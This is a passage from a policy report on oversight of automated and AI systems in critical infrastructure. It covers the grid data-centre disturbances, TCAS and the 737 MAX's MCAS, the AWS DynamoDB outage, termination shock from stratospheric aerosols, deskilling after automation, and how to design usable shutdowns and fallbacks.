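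In the best-known case, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia in July 2024 caused a series of brief voltage dips. Data centres switch to backup power when the supply is disturbed, to protect their computers. Many did so at almost the same moment, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Generation then exceeded demand, and the grid's frequency and voltage rose. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* reports that voltage reached 7% above nominal and that operators then disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down.

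The operators did their job well, but they could only deal with the aftermath. Each data centre's protection also worked as its owner intended. The danger came from many owners choosing similar settings, much as many trading firms' separate decisions to pause drained the market of liquidity in the Flash Crash.

NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) includes the April draft of the alert, which calls for grid companies to take seven actions. Most concern preparation, which is the right emphasis for events that last only seconds. These include collecting data centres' protection settings, studying how the centres would respond to a fault, testing them before they connect, and installing recorders to capture disturbances.

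Under the seventh action, control-room staff should set up direct communication with data centres and send them operating instructions to prevent emergencies. The data centres "should comply" within the limits of their equipment. The equivalent phrase for a power station in IRO-001 is "shall comply". Data centres had no duty to comply because NERC's registration rules did not cover them. Under the draft, grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and answer questions about it by 3 August, but would face no penalty for not taking the seven actions.

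NERC is trying to close the gap by requiring large computing sites to register, and it aimed to adopt a first binding standard for them in December 2026. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* expects the standards to take effect in 2027 if FERC approves them. A binding duty to obey would help when trouble builds over several minutes, though an order to cut a data centre's power could also stop any AI running there. It would not have helped in Virginia, where the demand disappeared before anyone could give an order.

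Software may eventually give some of the orders. In December 2025 the British grid company National Grid and its partners tested a program from the start-up Emerald AI at a London data centre. Over five days they sent it more than 200 simulated grid events. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that the program adjusted demand to the requested level every time, cutting it by up to 40% while critical work continued. The program directly controlled a customer's demand, not the grid. The test covered only 96 processors, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if hundreds of large sites responded to the same signal at once.

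### Could an AI lawfully give an order?

Under current North American rules, an AI system is probably not allowed to give orders in a control room, if "order" means an operating instruction. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by "operating personnel" and a system operator as an individual at a control centre. It excludes discussion of options from the definition of an operating instruction, and an AI's recommendation would count as such discussion. However, IRO-001, TOP-001 and PER-003 don't mention AI, and NERC wrote them for control rooms in which only people could plausibly give a spoken command.

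Suppose that at three in the morning a coordinator's AI detects that a line will soon overload, and works out that a certain power station should cut its output by 300 megawatts. It could bring this about in three ways:

- It shows the recommendation to the certified operator on duty, who agrees and phones the power station. This is an ordinary operating instruction, and the operator gave it.
- It phones the power station itself, in a synthetic voice. The station's staff could reasonably doubt that they have a duty to obey, because no operating personnel gave the command.
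- It sends a new output target straight to the station's control system. Conventional dispatch software already sends such targets every few minutes, and IRO-001 lets a coordinator act directly as well as by instruction.

The rules are therefore least clear about an AI that gives orders to people, and they more readily accommodate one that sends targets directly to control systems, even though the direct route is less safe. A person can question a strange order or refuse it on one of the permitted grounds, whereas a control system will follow a strange target unless someone has programmed a limit. PER-003 requires a certified person at the desk but does not limit how much of the desk's work a machine may do.

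If the order were wrong, the grid company would answer for it first. NERC and FERC can penalise the organisations on NERC's register, and federal law allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. An AI developer that only supplies the software is not on the register, so the grid company would have to recover its losses through its contract with the developer.

The certified operator would probably also be responsible for an AI's decisions. The closest rule, in PER-003, covers uncertified staff and leaves ultimate responsibility with the supervising operator. That is fair when the supervisor sits beside a trainee who makes a few decisions an hour, because the supervisor can follow each one and step in. An operator who supervises an AI that adjusts hundreds of power stations every few minutes cannot do this, and would be responsible for decisions that nobody could have checked.

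NERC could address this by treating an AI with direct control more like a relay than a trainee. Engineers must justify a relay's settings before it goes into service, and nobody blames the operator on duty when it disconnects a line in a tenth of a second. Similarly, the people who approved the AI and set its operating limits would be responsible for what it did within them, while the operator on duty would be responsible only for what a person at that desk could have seen and had time to stop.

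## Who should prevail when the person and the machine disagree?

Neither the person nor the machine should always prevail. Always giving a human the last word would have been wrong in at least one of three well-investigated aviation cases, all involving conventional automation. Over Überlingen in 2002, a crew followed an air traffic controller instead of the plane's collision-avoidance system, and 71 people died. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation was wrong and the crews could not stop it in time. On a Germanwings flight in 2015, the co-pilot deliberately crashed the plane.

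### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and recalculates every second how long remains until the closest approach. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air-accident investigators, describes how it handles two equipped aircraft that converge at cruising height:

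1. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, each crew hears "traffic, traffic", a warning to look out and get ready.
2. At about 35 seconds, the two TCAS units agree on a vertical escape. One crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Pilots call this instruction a resolution advisory.
3. Each pilot disconnects the autopilot and begins the manoeuvre within five seconds.
4. If the aircraft are still too close, TCAS calls for a steeper climb or descent. Under some conditions it can reverse both instructions.

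On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were converging at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling both from two workstations while guiding a third aircraft in to land. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

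| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews heard "traffic, traffic". |
| 43 | The controller ordered the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's pilot complied. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend. |
| 33 | A co-pilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. |
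| 29 | The controller repeated his order. He then placed the Boeing to the Tupolev's right, when it was to the left. |
| 22 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend faster, and its pilot did. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller did not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster. It was still descending. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

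The controller's order was late, but it would probably have worked by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the two would have passed with roughly that much height between them. They would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

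TCAS could not correct the mistake. To prevent frequent reversals, its designers allowed it to reverse its instructions only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. These two stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude as they descended. A later version of the software, now compulsory in Europe, handles this situation better.

### Why TCAS now outranks the controller

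The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". A sentence telling pilots to follow TCAS over a controller did exist, but in training guidance from 1997. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments from the United Nations' aviation agency, repeated it eight weeks after the collision. (ACAS is the agency's name for this kind of system.)

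There had been a warning in January 2001, when two wide-bodied aircraft nearly collided over Japan and passengers and crew were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes that both there and at Überlingen, a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS advisory and a crew flew the opposite way to the advisory. Japan's investigators published their report on the near-collision on 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

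Under the procedures ICAO adopted in 2003, pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if a controller has told them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre against it. They may refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, much as a power station may refuse a grid operating instruction that would damage its equipment. Warnings of a stall, a sudden change of wind or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path.

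This order is partly due to the quality of the data. FlightGlobal reports that a controller's radar is less accurate than TCAS and updates more slowly, which matters most when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The controller may also not know that TCAS has intervened. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report it, partly because the radio channel was busy.

The stronger reason is that the two aircraft must do different things. Suppose each crew flies against its advisory with probability x, independently of the other. They go the same way if exactly one of them does so, which has probability

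2x(1 − x).

If x is 6%, this comes to about 11%, so letting each crew use its own judgement nearly doubles the chance of a clash. If both crews disobeyed, they would miss each other. Following the same plan therefore matters more than having the best one. ICAO adds that a crew that ignores its advisory leaves the other aircraft worse protected than if the first had carried no TCAS, because the other aircraft's unit is already locked into a matching manoeuvre.

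The pilot still flies the aircraft and can refuse a TCAS instruction. The BFU considered it right in principle for the pilot to have the final decision, but observed that he has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

### How often pilots obey

Pilots follow collision-avoidance advisories less often than the rule requires. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check each aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after an advisory began, and again at 12 seconds if the advisory was still in force.

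| Advisory | Correct at 8 s | Correct at 12 s | Wrong direction at 8 s | Wrong direction at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 21% | 18% | 16% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Level off | 43% | 63% | 42% | 19% |
| All types assessed | 38% | 55% | 34% | 17% |

Checking at 8 seconds is a stricter test than it looks, because a pilot has 5 seconds to react and the aircraft then needs about 3 more to reach the required vertical speed from level flight. Many of the "wrong direction" cases at 8 seconds were probably aircraft that had been told to level off and were still slowing their climb or descent. The climb advisories are more worrying, because in 15 of the 91 that lasted at least 12 seconds, the aircraft was descending at that point despite being told to climb, which is what the Tupolev did.

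Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots by the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL and an airline association, found that pilots had not followed 15% of advisories and had responded in the opposite direction to 6%. The most common reason for not following one was that they could see the other aircraft, which is a poor reason at night. The Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing, and their navigator predicted that it would pass beneath them.

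Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed with more height between them when pilots followed the advisory correctly. But FlightGlobal quotes the study as being "not well placed" to determine directly whether disobedience made flying less safe. In most encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so there was no second manoeuvre to match. EUROCONTROL separately reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft came too close in mid-flight. In two of the seven most serious, crews had failed to follow TCAS and only luck prevented a collision.

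A rule that the machine prevails is therefore only part of the solution. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow the advisory correctly, and if the autopilot is engaged, it flies the manoeuvre. The pilot then moves from in the loop to on the loop for a task that lasts less than a minute. The function cannot help if TCAS is off or in a mode that gives only warnings. Michalski and Drozdowski found the warning-only mode on about 0.6% of airline flights, and in most cases they suspected that the crew had chosen it by mistake.

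### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX because its larger engines tended to lift the nose when the wings met the air at a steep angle. A small vane on each side of the nose measured that angle, but MCAS used only one. If the reading was too high while the pilot flew by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds, which pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pressing the trim switches on the control column. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

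On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's KNKT records that the captain countered MCAS, an automated system that was pushing the nose down, more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. If a pilot cancels only 2 of every 2.5 degrees that MCAS moves the tail's stabilizer, the error grows by half a degree each cycle and reaches 2.5 degrees after five cycles.

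The crew could see that the captain's instruments disagreed with the first officer's, and the captain's control column was shaking to warn of an imminent stall. They could also see the trim wheel turning beside them, but no display identified MCAS as the cause, and their manuals did not describe it. *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, calls the system "undisclosed". An alert for disagreement between the two vanes didn't work on this aircraft because Boeing's software enabled it only with an optional display.

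One remedy was to cut electrical power to the tail's trim motor with two switches in the cockpit. The crew of the previous flight had done this when the same aircraft behaved the same way. That crew landed safely, but their written report of the fault was incomplete. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. When the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

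On paper, then, the pilots had final authority on both flights. Boeing had assumed they would recognise the problem and react within four seconds. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The assumption still passed a certification process in which Boeing employees did some of the regulator's work.

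The redesign reduced what MCAS could do. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the software now uses readings from both vanes and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can never move the tail so far that a pilot could not hold the nose up by pulling on the control column. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is right, so switching MCAS off and leaving the aircraft to the pilots is a sensible default.

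### Germanwings

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet over France. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft followed that setting and struck a mountainside in the Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2016 that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately while suffering from a serious mental illness that he had hidden from his employer.

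Others knew that something was wrong. The captain pounded on the door, controllers called repeatedly, and an automatic warning that the ground was near sounded in the cockpit. Neither the people nor the warning system could change the aircraft's course. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines had reinforced cockpit doors on the assumption that any threat would come from outside, and the person inside could block the emergency entry code for several minutes.

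Within days of the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, although it later let airlines decide. The BEA, France's accident investigator, concentrated on pilots' mental health and on when doctors should break confidentiality. It did not recommend changing the cockpit door, because a door that could always be opened from outside would bring back the risk of hijacking.

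### Should a machine be able to refuse?

A machine that blocked the co-pilot's command would probably have saved the passengers. The aircraft's warning system detected that the plane was approaching the ground, and the automatic pull-up on some F-16 fighters shows that engineers can connect such a warning to the controls. People also fall ill, panic or act under threat, and an unlimited override makes everyone else's safety depend on one person's state of mind.

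However, when wrong actions are rare, most of the machine's interventions would be mistaken, as most of a human reviewer's stops are. If one flight in 50 million has a pilot who intends to crash, and a protective system wrongly takes over on one flight in a million, it makes about 50 mistaken takeovers for every justified one. If people on the ground could take control remotely, attackers might be able to as well. And no designer can foresee every emergency in which exceeding the system's limits is the safest choice.

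The harm done by a mistaken intervention depends mainly on how strong the intervention is. A system that refused to fly below the height of the surrounding mountains would do little damage if it wrongly kept an aircraft a thousand feet too high for a minute. MCAS was dangerous when it was wrong because it pushed the aircraft's nose down hard and repeatedly. There is therefore a good case for letting machines block a few extreme commands, but a much weaker one for letting them take control. Even a block needs an emergency override, such as one that requires a second qualified person to agree.

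### What decides the matter

Four questions separate the cases better than asking whether a human or a machine gave the instruction.

| Question | Überlingen | 737 MAX | Germanwings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the better information? | TCAS | The crew, who could compare both sets of instruments | The captain and the ground-warning system |
| Who had time to act? | TCAS, and a crew that obeyed at once | The crew, if they had known what to look for | The captain and the controllers, who lacked the means |
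| Did two parties' actions have to match? | Yes | No | No |
| Did everyone know the rule beforehand? | No, the rules conflicted | No, crews had not heard of MCAS | Yes, and the co-pilot exploited it |
| Who should have prevailed? | TCAS | The crew | Anyone but the co-pilot |

The first consideration should be whether everyone's actions have to match. If they do, everyone has to follow a single coordinator, even one whose plan is only adequate, because a better plan that only half of them follow can be worse than either plan followed by all. If they don't, the party with better information should prevail, provided it has time to act. If it doesn't have time, a limit or rule set in advance has to apply instead. The people involved have to learn this ranking before an emergency for it to work. The Tupolev's crew had classroom training on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator.

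Any ranking of person and machine assumes that whichever comes first is trying to prevent harm. The Germanwings crash showed that this assumption can fail, so no one person or machine should be able to carry out an extreme and irreversible action alone.

### When a state's engineer objects

Suppose an AI schedules releases from dams in several states that share a river system, and an engineer at one of the dams objects to today's schedule. Whether she or the AI should prevail depends on her reason for objecting.

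The operator of the eastern dam may want to release water early because her reservoir is rising. The northern dam is releasing 600 cubic metres a second until noon, and the AI has scheduled the same amount from the eastern dam for the afternoon. The channel below where the two rivers meet can carry 900. If she starts at nine, the combined flow will reach 1,200 and the towns downstream will flood. The two releases have to be coordinated and the AI monitors both dams, so its schedule should stand.

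If she sees water seeping through the dam wall, she should prevail, because she has information the AI lacks and waiting could destroy the dam. Pilots may likewise refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Her refusal has to reach the AI and the northern dam immediately, without depending on a phone call, so that the northern dam can cut its flow to 300. The AI should then treat her release as fixed and plan around it, as a controller must once a pilot reports following TCAS.

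She may instead report that the AI's gauge shows two metres more water than the scale painted on the dam. Until someone has checked which reading is right, the AI should stop using that gauge and keep to a release that the states have agreed in advance for such cases. Like the redesigned MCAS, it should not make large changes based on one disputed sensor.

She may also object that her state deserves more water. Better data won't settle that, and neither she nor the AI has the right to decide it. The schedule should stand while the states' representatives consider the complaint, provided that every town keeps its minimum supply. Towns need that minimum because a hospital can't wait until next week for missing water, though a farmer perhaps can.

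Two people who work for different states should have to approve opening the gates far enough to flood land downstream, whether the engineer or the AI requests it. The states would need a rule for when nobody answers. The engineers and the northern dam's staff should also rehearse each kind of objection, including a drill in which the AI's schedule is wrong.

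## When is switching the system off itself dangerous?

Switching a system off is dangerous when the resource keeps changing without it, as a filling reservoir does, and nothing else can take over in time. A shutdown is safe only if

time to start the fallback < time to harm once the system is off.

Switching a system off can mean stopping it from making new decisions while its last decisions stay in force, or stopping the service altogether. In October 2025 a fault cut off one of Amazon's largest databases for more than two and a half hours, and many other services failed with it. Later that night, Amazon's engineers switched off, worldwide, the software that maintains the database's internet addresses, and the company reported no further harm from doing so.

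### How an address disappeared

DynamoDB, the database in question, stores data for customers and for many of Amazon's own services. The conventional automation that maintains its addresses has a Planner, which writes plans, and Enactors, which apply them. AWS runs three Enactors at separate sites in each region (a group of data centres), so that updates continue if one fails. Late on 19 October, two Enactors in the Northern Virginia region collided:

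1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in force. It then had to wait unusually long for its turn to make changes.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest one.
3. The second Enactor began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The first Enactor finally got its turn and put its old plan in force at the database's main address. It did not repeat the check it had made at the start.
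5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, and every numerical address for the database went with it.

Software that looked up the database now received a valid reply with no address in it. The next plan should have repaired this quickly, but a recovery feature blocked it. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript of a talk by the AWS engineer Craig Howard, explains that each update also saved a pointer to the previously active plan, so that staff could return to it if the new one was bad. The update and the save had to succeed together or not at all. Because there was no active plan left to point to, every update failed.

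The blog post *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) observes that the spare Enactors, the clean-up and the pointer were all meant to make the system more reliable. Each was a sensible protection against a particular failure, but nobody had foreseen how they would interact.

### Fourteen hours of repair

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The database's address disappeared. |
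| 12:38 AM | Engineers traced the outage to the address records. |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes brought back some internal services and repair tools. |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restored the records. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes. |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers began to clear a jam in the software that manages AWS's servers. |
| 5:38 AM | Engineers finished switching off the address automation worldwide. |
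| 1:50 PM | AWS's server-rental service recovered fully. |
| 2:20 PM | The event ended, apart from some leftover repairs. |

Engineers took 50 minutes to locate the fault and another 107 to restore the records. Howard said that hundreds of alarms went off for the responsible team alone. One pointed directly at the cause, but staff needed 15 minutes to find it among the others. The plans had long random identifiers, which tired people struggled to work with in the middle of the night. AWS had practised for the Enactors stalling, but many of its repair tools needed a working Enactor.

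Restoring the DynamoDB database then caused a second failure. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to keep renewing a short lease on each one, which requires DynamoDB. Leases had been expiring since midnight, and at 2:25 AM the software tried to renew them all. For example, a program that can renew 100 leases a minute, with each attempt timing out after 10 minutes, can handle 1,000 at once. If 10,000 arrive together, most time out while they wait and rejoin the queue, and the program can end up working on attempts that have already failed.

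AWS had no established recovery procedure for this jam. Engineers cautiously tried several remedies, then cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines. Customers could not start new servers until about 5:28 AM, three hours after the original fault had ended, and many requests still failed after that.

### Freezing instead of stopping

When AWS engineers switched off the address automation in the other regions, they knew a timing fault existed but not exactly what it was, and it could have struck anywhere. Howard said AWS could "freeze the world in place", because existing addresses keep working when nobody updates them. The freeze made it harder to add capacity, but AWS plans capacity weeks or months ahead, so it could wait.

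AWS had a tested fix by 22 October, installed it in one region by 24 October, and had the automation running everywhere again by 28 October. Some regions therefore ran on frozen plans for several days.

A freeze helps only if the last decision was good. In Northern Virginia at midnight, a freeze would have preserved the empty record. Freezing also becomes riskier with time, because traffic moves and machines fail while the old plan stays in force. An operator who relies on freezing should know how many hours or days the frozen state can last.

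On the same night, an automatic safeguard at AWS did more harm running than stopped. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to fail health checks because new servers had not finished joining the network. The results alternated between failure and success, and the safeguard took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers disabled it at 9:36 AM, which brought the capacity back, and enabled it again at 2:09 PM. Disabling it seems reasonable, even though customers had less protection against a real failure for four and a half hours.

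None of this is a good reason to maintain the address records by hand. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant who put AWS's availability at 99.95% over the five years to October 2025, including this outage.

### An automatic thermostat for the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has deployed it on a scale that would change the climate, and the automatic controller described here has run only in climate models. The case is still useful because stopping such a system suddenly could do more harm than letting it continue.

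NCAR's *Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project (GLENS)* describes 20 simulations from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, which ran from 2020 to 2099 with very high greenhouse-gas emissions. An algorithm had to hold three quantities at their 2020 values: the average global temperature, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. It repeated the same loop every simulated year:

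1. It compared the three quantities with their targets.
2. It calculated how much sulphur dioxide, the gas that forms the particles, to inject at each of four latitudes: 15 and 30 degrees north and south.
3. The model injected those amounts for a year and produced new temperatures to compare.

Injecting more in total cools the whole planet, and moving some of it north or south corrects an imbalance between the hemispheres. In simplified form, the rule for the total is

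next year's injection = planned amount + a × latest error + b × sum of past errors,

where the error is how far the temperature is above its target, and a and b are fixed numbers. The sum of past errors allows a small error that persists for years to build up into a large enough correction. This is conventional automation.

In *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*, Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of algorithm for a second set of simulations, called ARISE. These simulations assume moderate emissions and injections that begin in 2035, and the algorithm keeps the planet about 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation.

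A committee would have time to review four numbers a year, but it might not know whether they were right. A reviewer of the ARISE paper was struck that the algorithm had put a much larger share of the sulphur into the southern hemisphere than it had in GLENS, for reasons researchers were still investigating. An overseer who saw such a shift in real life would have to decide whether the algorithm had responded correctly to the climate or had gone wrong.

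People might sometimes improve on the ARISE algorithm. Diao and Hurrell found that El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that comes and goes, significantly affects it. An El Niño year can lead to a larger injection the next year, when the Pacific may already be cooling, so the delayed response could make global temperatures swing more. A climate scientist who knew that El Niño was ending could override the increase, and would have months to make the case first.

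### Termination shock

Particles injected into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If injections stopped, most of the particles would fall out within a year or two, and the masked warming would come back far faster than it had built up. Climate scientists call this termination shock.

*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) describes two delays that slow the warming after a shutdown. About 37% of the particles would remain after a year. The planet also takes time to warm. After a sudden change in the energy it absorbs, about a quarter of the eventual warming appears within a year and half within a decade. Together, these delays give a rough timetable for a layer of particles that had been masking 2°C of warming.

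| Time after injections stop | Particles left | Masked warming that has returned | In degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | Less than 1% | Less than 0.01°C |
| 6 months | 61% | About 5% | 0.1°C |
| 1 year | 37% | About 12% | 0.2°C |
| 10 years | Almost none | About 50% | 1°C |

The 1°C in the first decade would come on top of any warming from new emissions. Without aerosols, models project that warming would peak at about 0.5°C a decade under very high emissions and 0.2°C under deep cuts. The table is a rule-of-thumb estimate, and a full climate simulation could give different figures. But a sudden stop would leave people and ecosystems much less time to adapt.

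Parker and Irvine accept that the danger is real but argue that it is avoidable. A termination shock requires a large amount of masked warming, a sudden stop, and an interruption that lasts many months. If several countries kept spare aircraft and equipment, one of them could resume injections before the temperature rose much. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* allows a year or two for resuming injections, while Parker and Irvine allow a few months. Judging by the table, they disagree mostly about how much warming is tolerable in the meantime.

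Cost probably wouldn't prevent a restart either. Parker and Irvine assume $50 billion for the initial equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run it. They calculate that the United States or China could pay for this on its own with less than 1% of its national income, even after a disaster had destroyed 70% of that income.

Parker and Irvine's argument is convincing for physical attacks, since no one could easily destroy hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, but less so for a failure in shared software. They acknowledge that a cyberattack might disable the whole system at once, and spare aircraft controlled by the same algorithm would not help. They also acknowledge that countries might neglect to build the backup, and cite the failed flood defences of New Orleans as a precedent.

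If many countries have the backup capacity to keep the injections going, no single country can end them, even one that is suffering serious harm from them.

If overseers lose confidence in the algorithm but not in the injections, they could switch off the algorithm and keep injecting last year's amounts, much as AWS kept its last good addresses. If greenhouse gases were adding 0.5°C a decade, the planet would warm by about 0.1°C over two years, roughly as much as in the first six months after injections stopped completely. Scientists could use those two years to repair the algorithm or to set the amounts themselves.

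Even if the injections were causing harm, people would have to phase them out slowly. Parker and Irvine calculate that keeping the extra warming to 0.2°C a decade would mean taking 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) asks that any aerosol system be able to phase down over "years to a decade". At Parker and Irvine's rate, a decade is long enough to withdraw only about 0.2°C of cooling. A system that provided no more cooling than that could be stopped at almost any time, but each further 0.1°C would add five years to the phase-out.

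### Why fallback operation decays

Spare aircraft are of little use without crews who can fly them and scientists who can set the injections without the algorithm. A fallback that worked when the main system opened may not work ten years later, often because people have lost the skills to run it.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why automation can leave people poorly prepared to take control. She had studied industrial plant operators, and her argument concerned conventional automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the automation fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and the automation has removed their daily practice. They also need more skill than they did in ordinary manual work, because they have to take over when something unusual has happened.

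Operators also lose track of the plant's current condition. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants came in before their shifts to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has to decide what to do without that preparation. She also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant had usually learned their skills by running it manually, but that their successors would not have. People get less practice as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

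Some of the first direct evidence about modern AI comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 but switched it on only on certain days.

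The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points is statistically significant, but the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

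The comparison was not randomised, so the AI may not have caused the whole fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or some longer trend could also explain it. The patients seen afterwards were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that most of the growths the doctors missed were less dangerous ones.

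A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. This measure is cruder than the one in the Polish study, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

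Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work unaided again. That would be reassuring for a hospital, but much less so for a power grid, whose staff would need their skills in the first minutes after the AI failed. Neither study covers years of use or a sudden emergency.

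The system also changes while its fallback stays the same. After the AWS outage, engineers built a mathematical model of the address software and found that the original design did not contain the fault. Small changes over the years had introduced it, so even a perfect safety check at the start would have missed it. An operator who tests a fallback only once will likewise miss any faults that later changes introduce.

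### What a usable shutdown needs

A law can require an off switch, as a clause that Montana's legislators deleted from a 2025 bill would have done. But the operator first has to decide what state the resource should be in once the system is off, which is harder than providing the switch. For AWS's addresses, the safe state was the last good plan. For a dam in a storm, holding the gates where they are could be disastrous, so it is better to have a simple controller open them, as in runtime assurance. Each safe state needs a time limit and a named person who must act before that limit expires.

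If there is time, the operator should withdraw the system in stages. An AI that runs a water network might first lose the power to make unusual changes, then have to work within tighter limits, and then only advise staff who operate the valves. Staff can check at each stage that the pressure is steady before they take over more of the work. If the AI is doing serious harm, they should be able to skip the stages and go straight to the safe state.

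Operators also need to switch the system back on in stages. AWS restored its repaired automation in one region before the others and gradually removed the limits on customers' requests. If every pump in a water network restarted at once, the surge could burst pipes that had survived the shutdown.

People also need regular practice with real equipment. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical, though she warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not imagined. Operators' tools have to work without the main system, and a tired person must be able to read them. An exercise could test this by disconnecting the tools from the main system and flooding the screens with alarms.

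Howard described a related choice between a separate route for urgent changes and a single route for all changes. A separate route keeps routine work from getting in the way of urgent changes, but it may have stopped working by the time anyone needs it. Staff find faults early in a single route because they use it every day, but one fault can block every change, as happened in October. An operator that chooses a separate route should send some routine work through it every week.

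Drills show whether staff can run the infrastructure when the system is switched off. *A-CPES* proposes holding takeover drills periodically, and operators should also hold one after every major change to the system. Each drill should measure how long staff need to take over and how much of the load they can carry. If an AI supplies water to ten cities and the operator's staff can manage only six by hand, the operator should train more people or install simpler controllers before connecting an eleventh.

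## What legal authority exists to override or stop an AI system?

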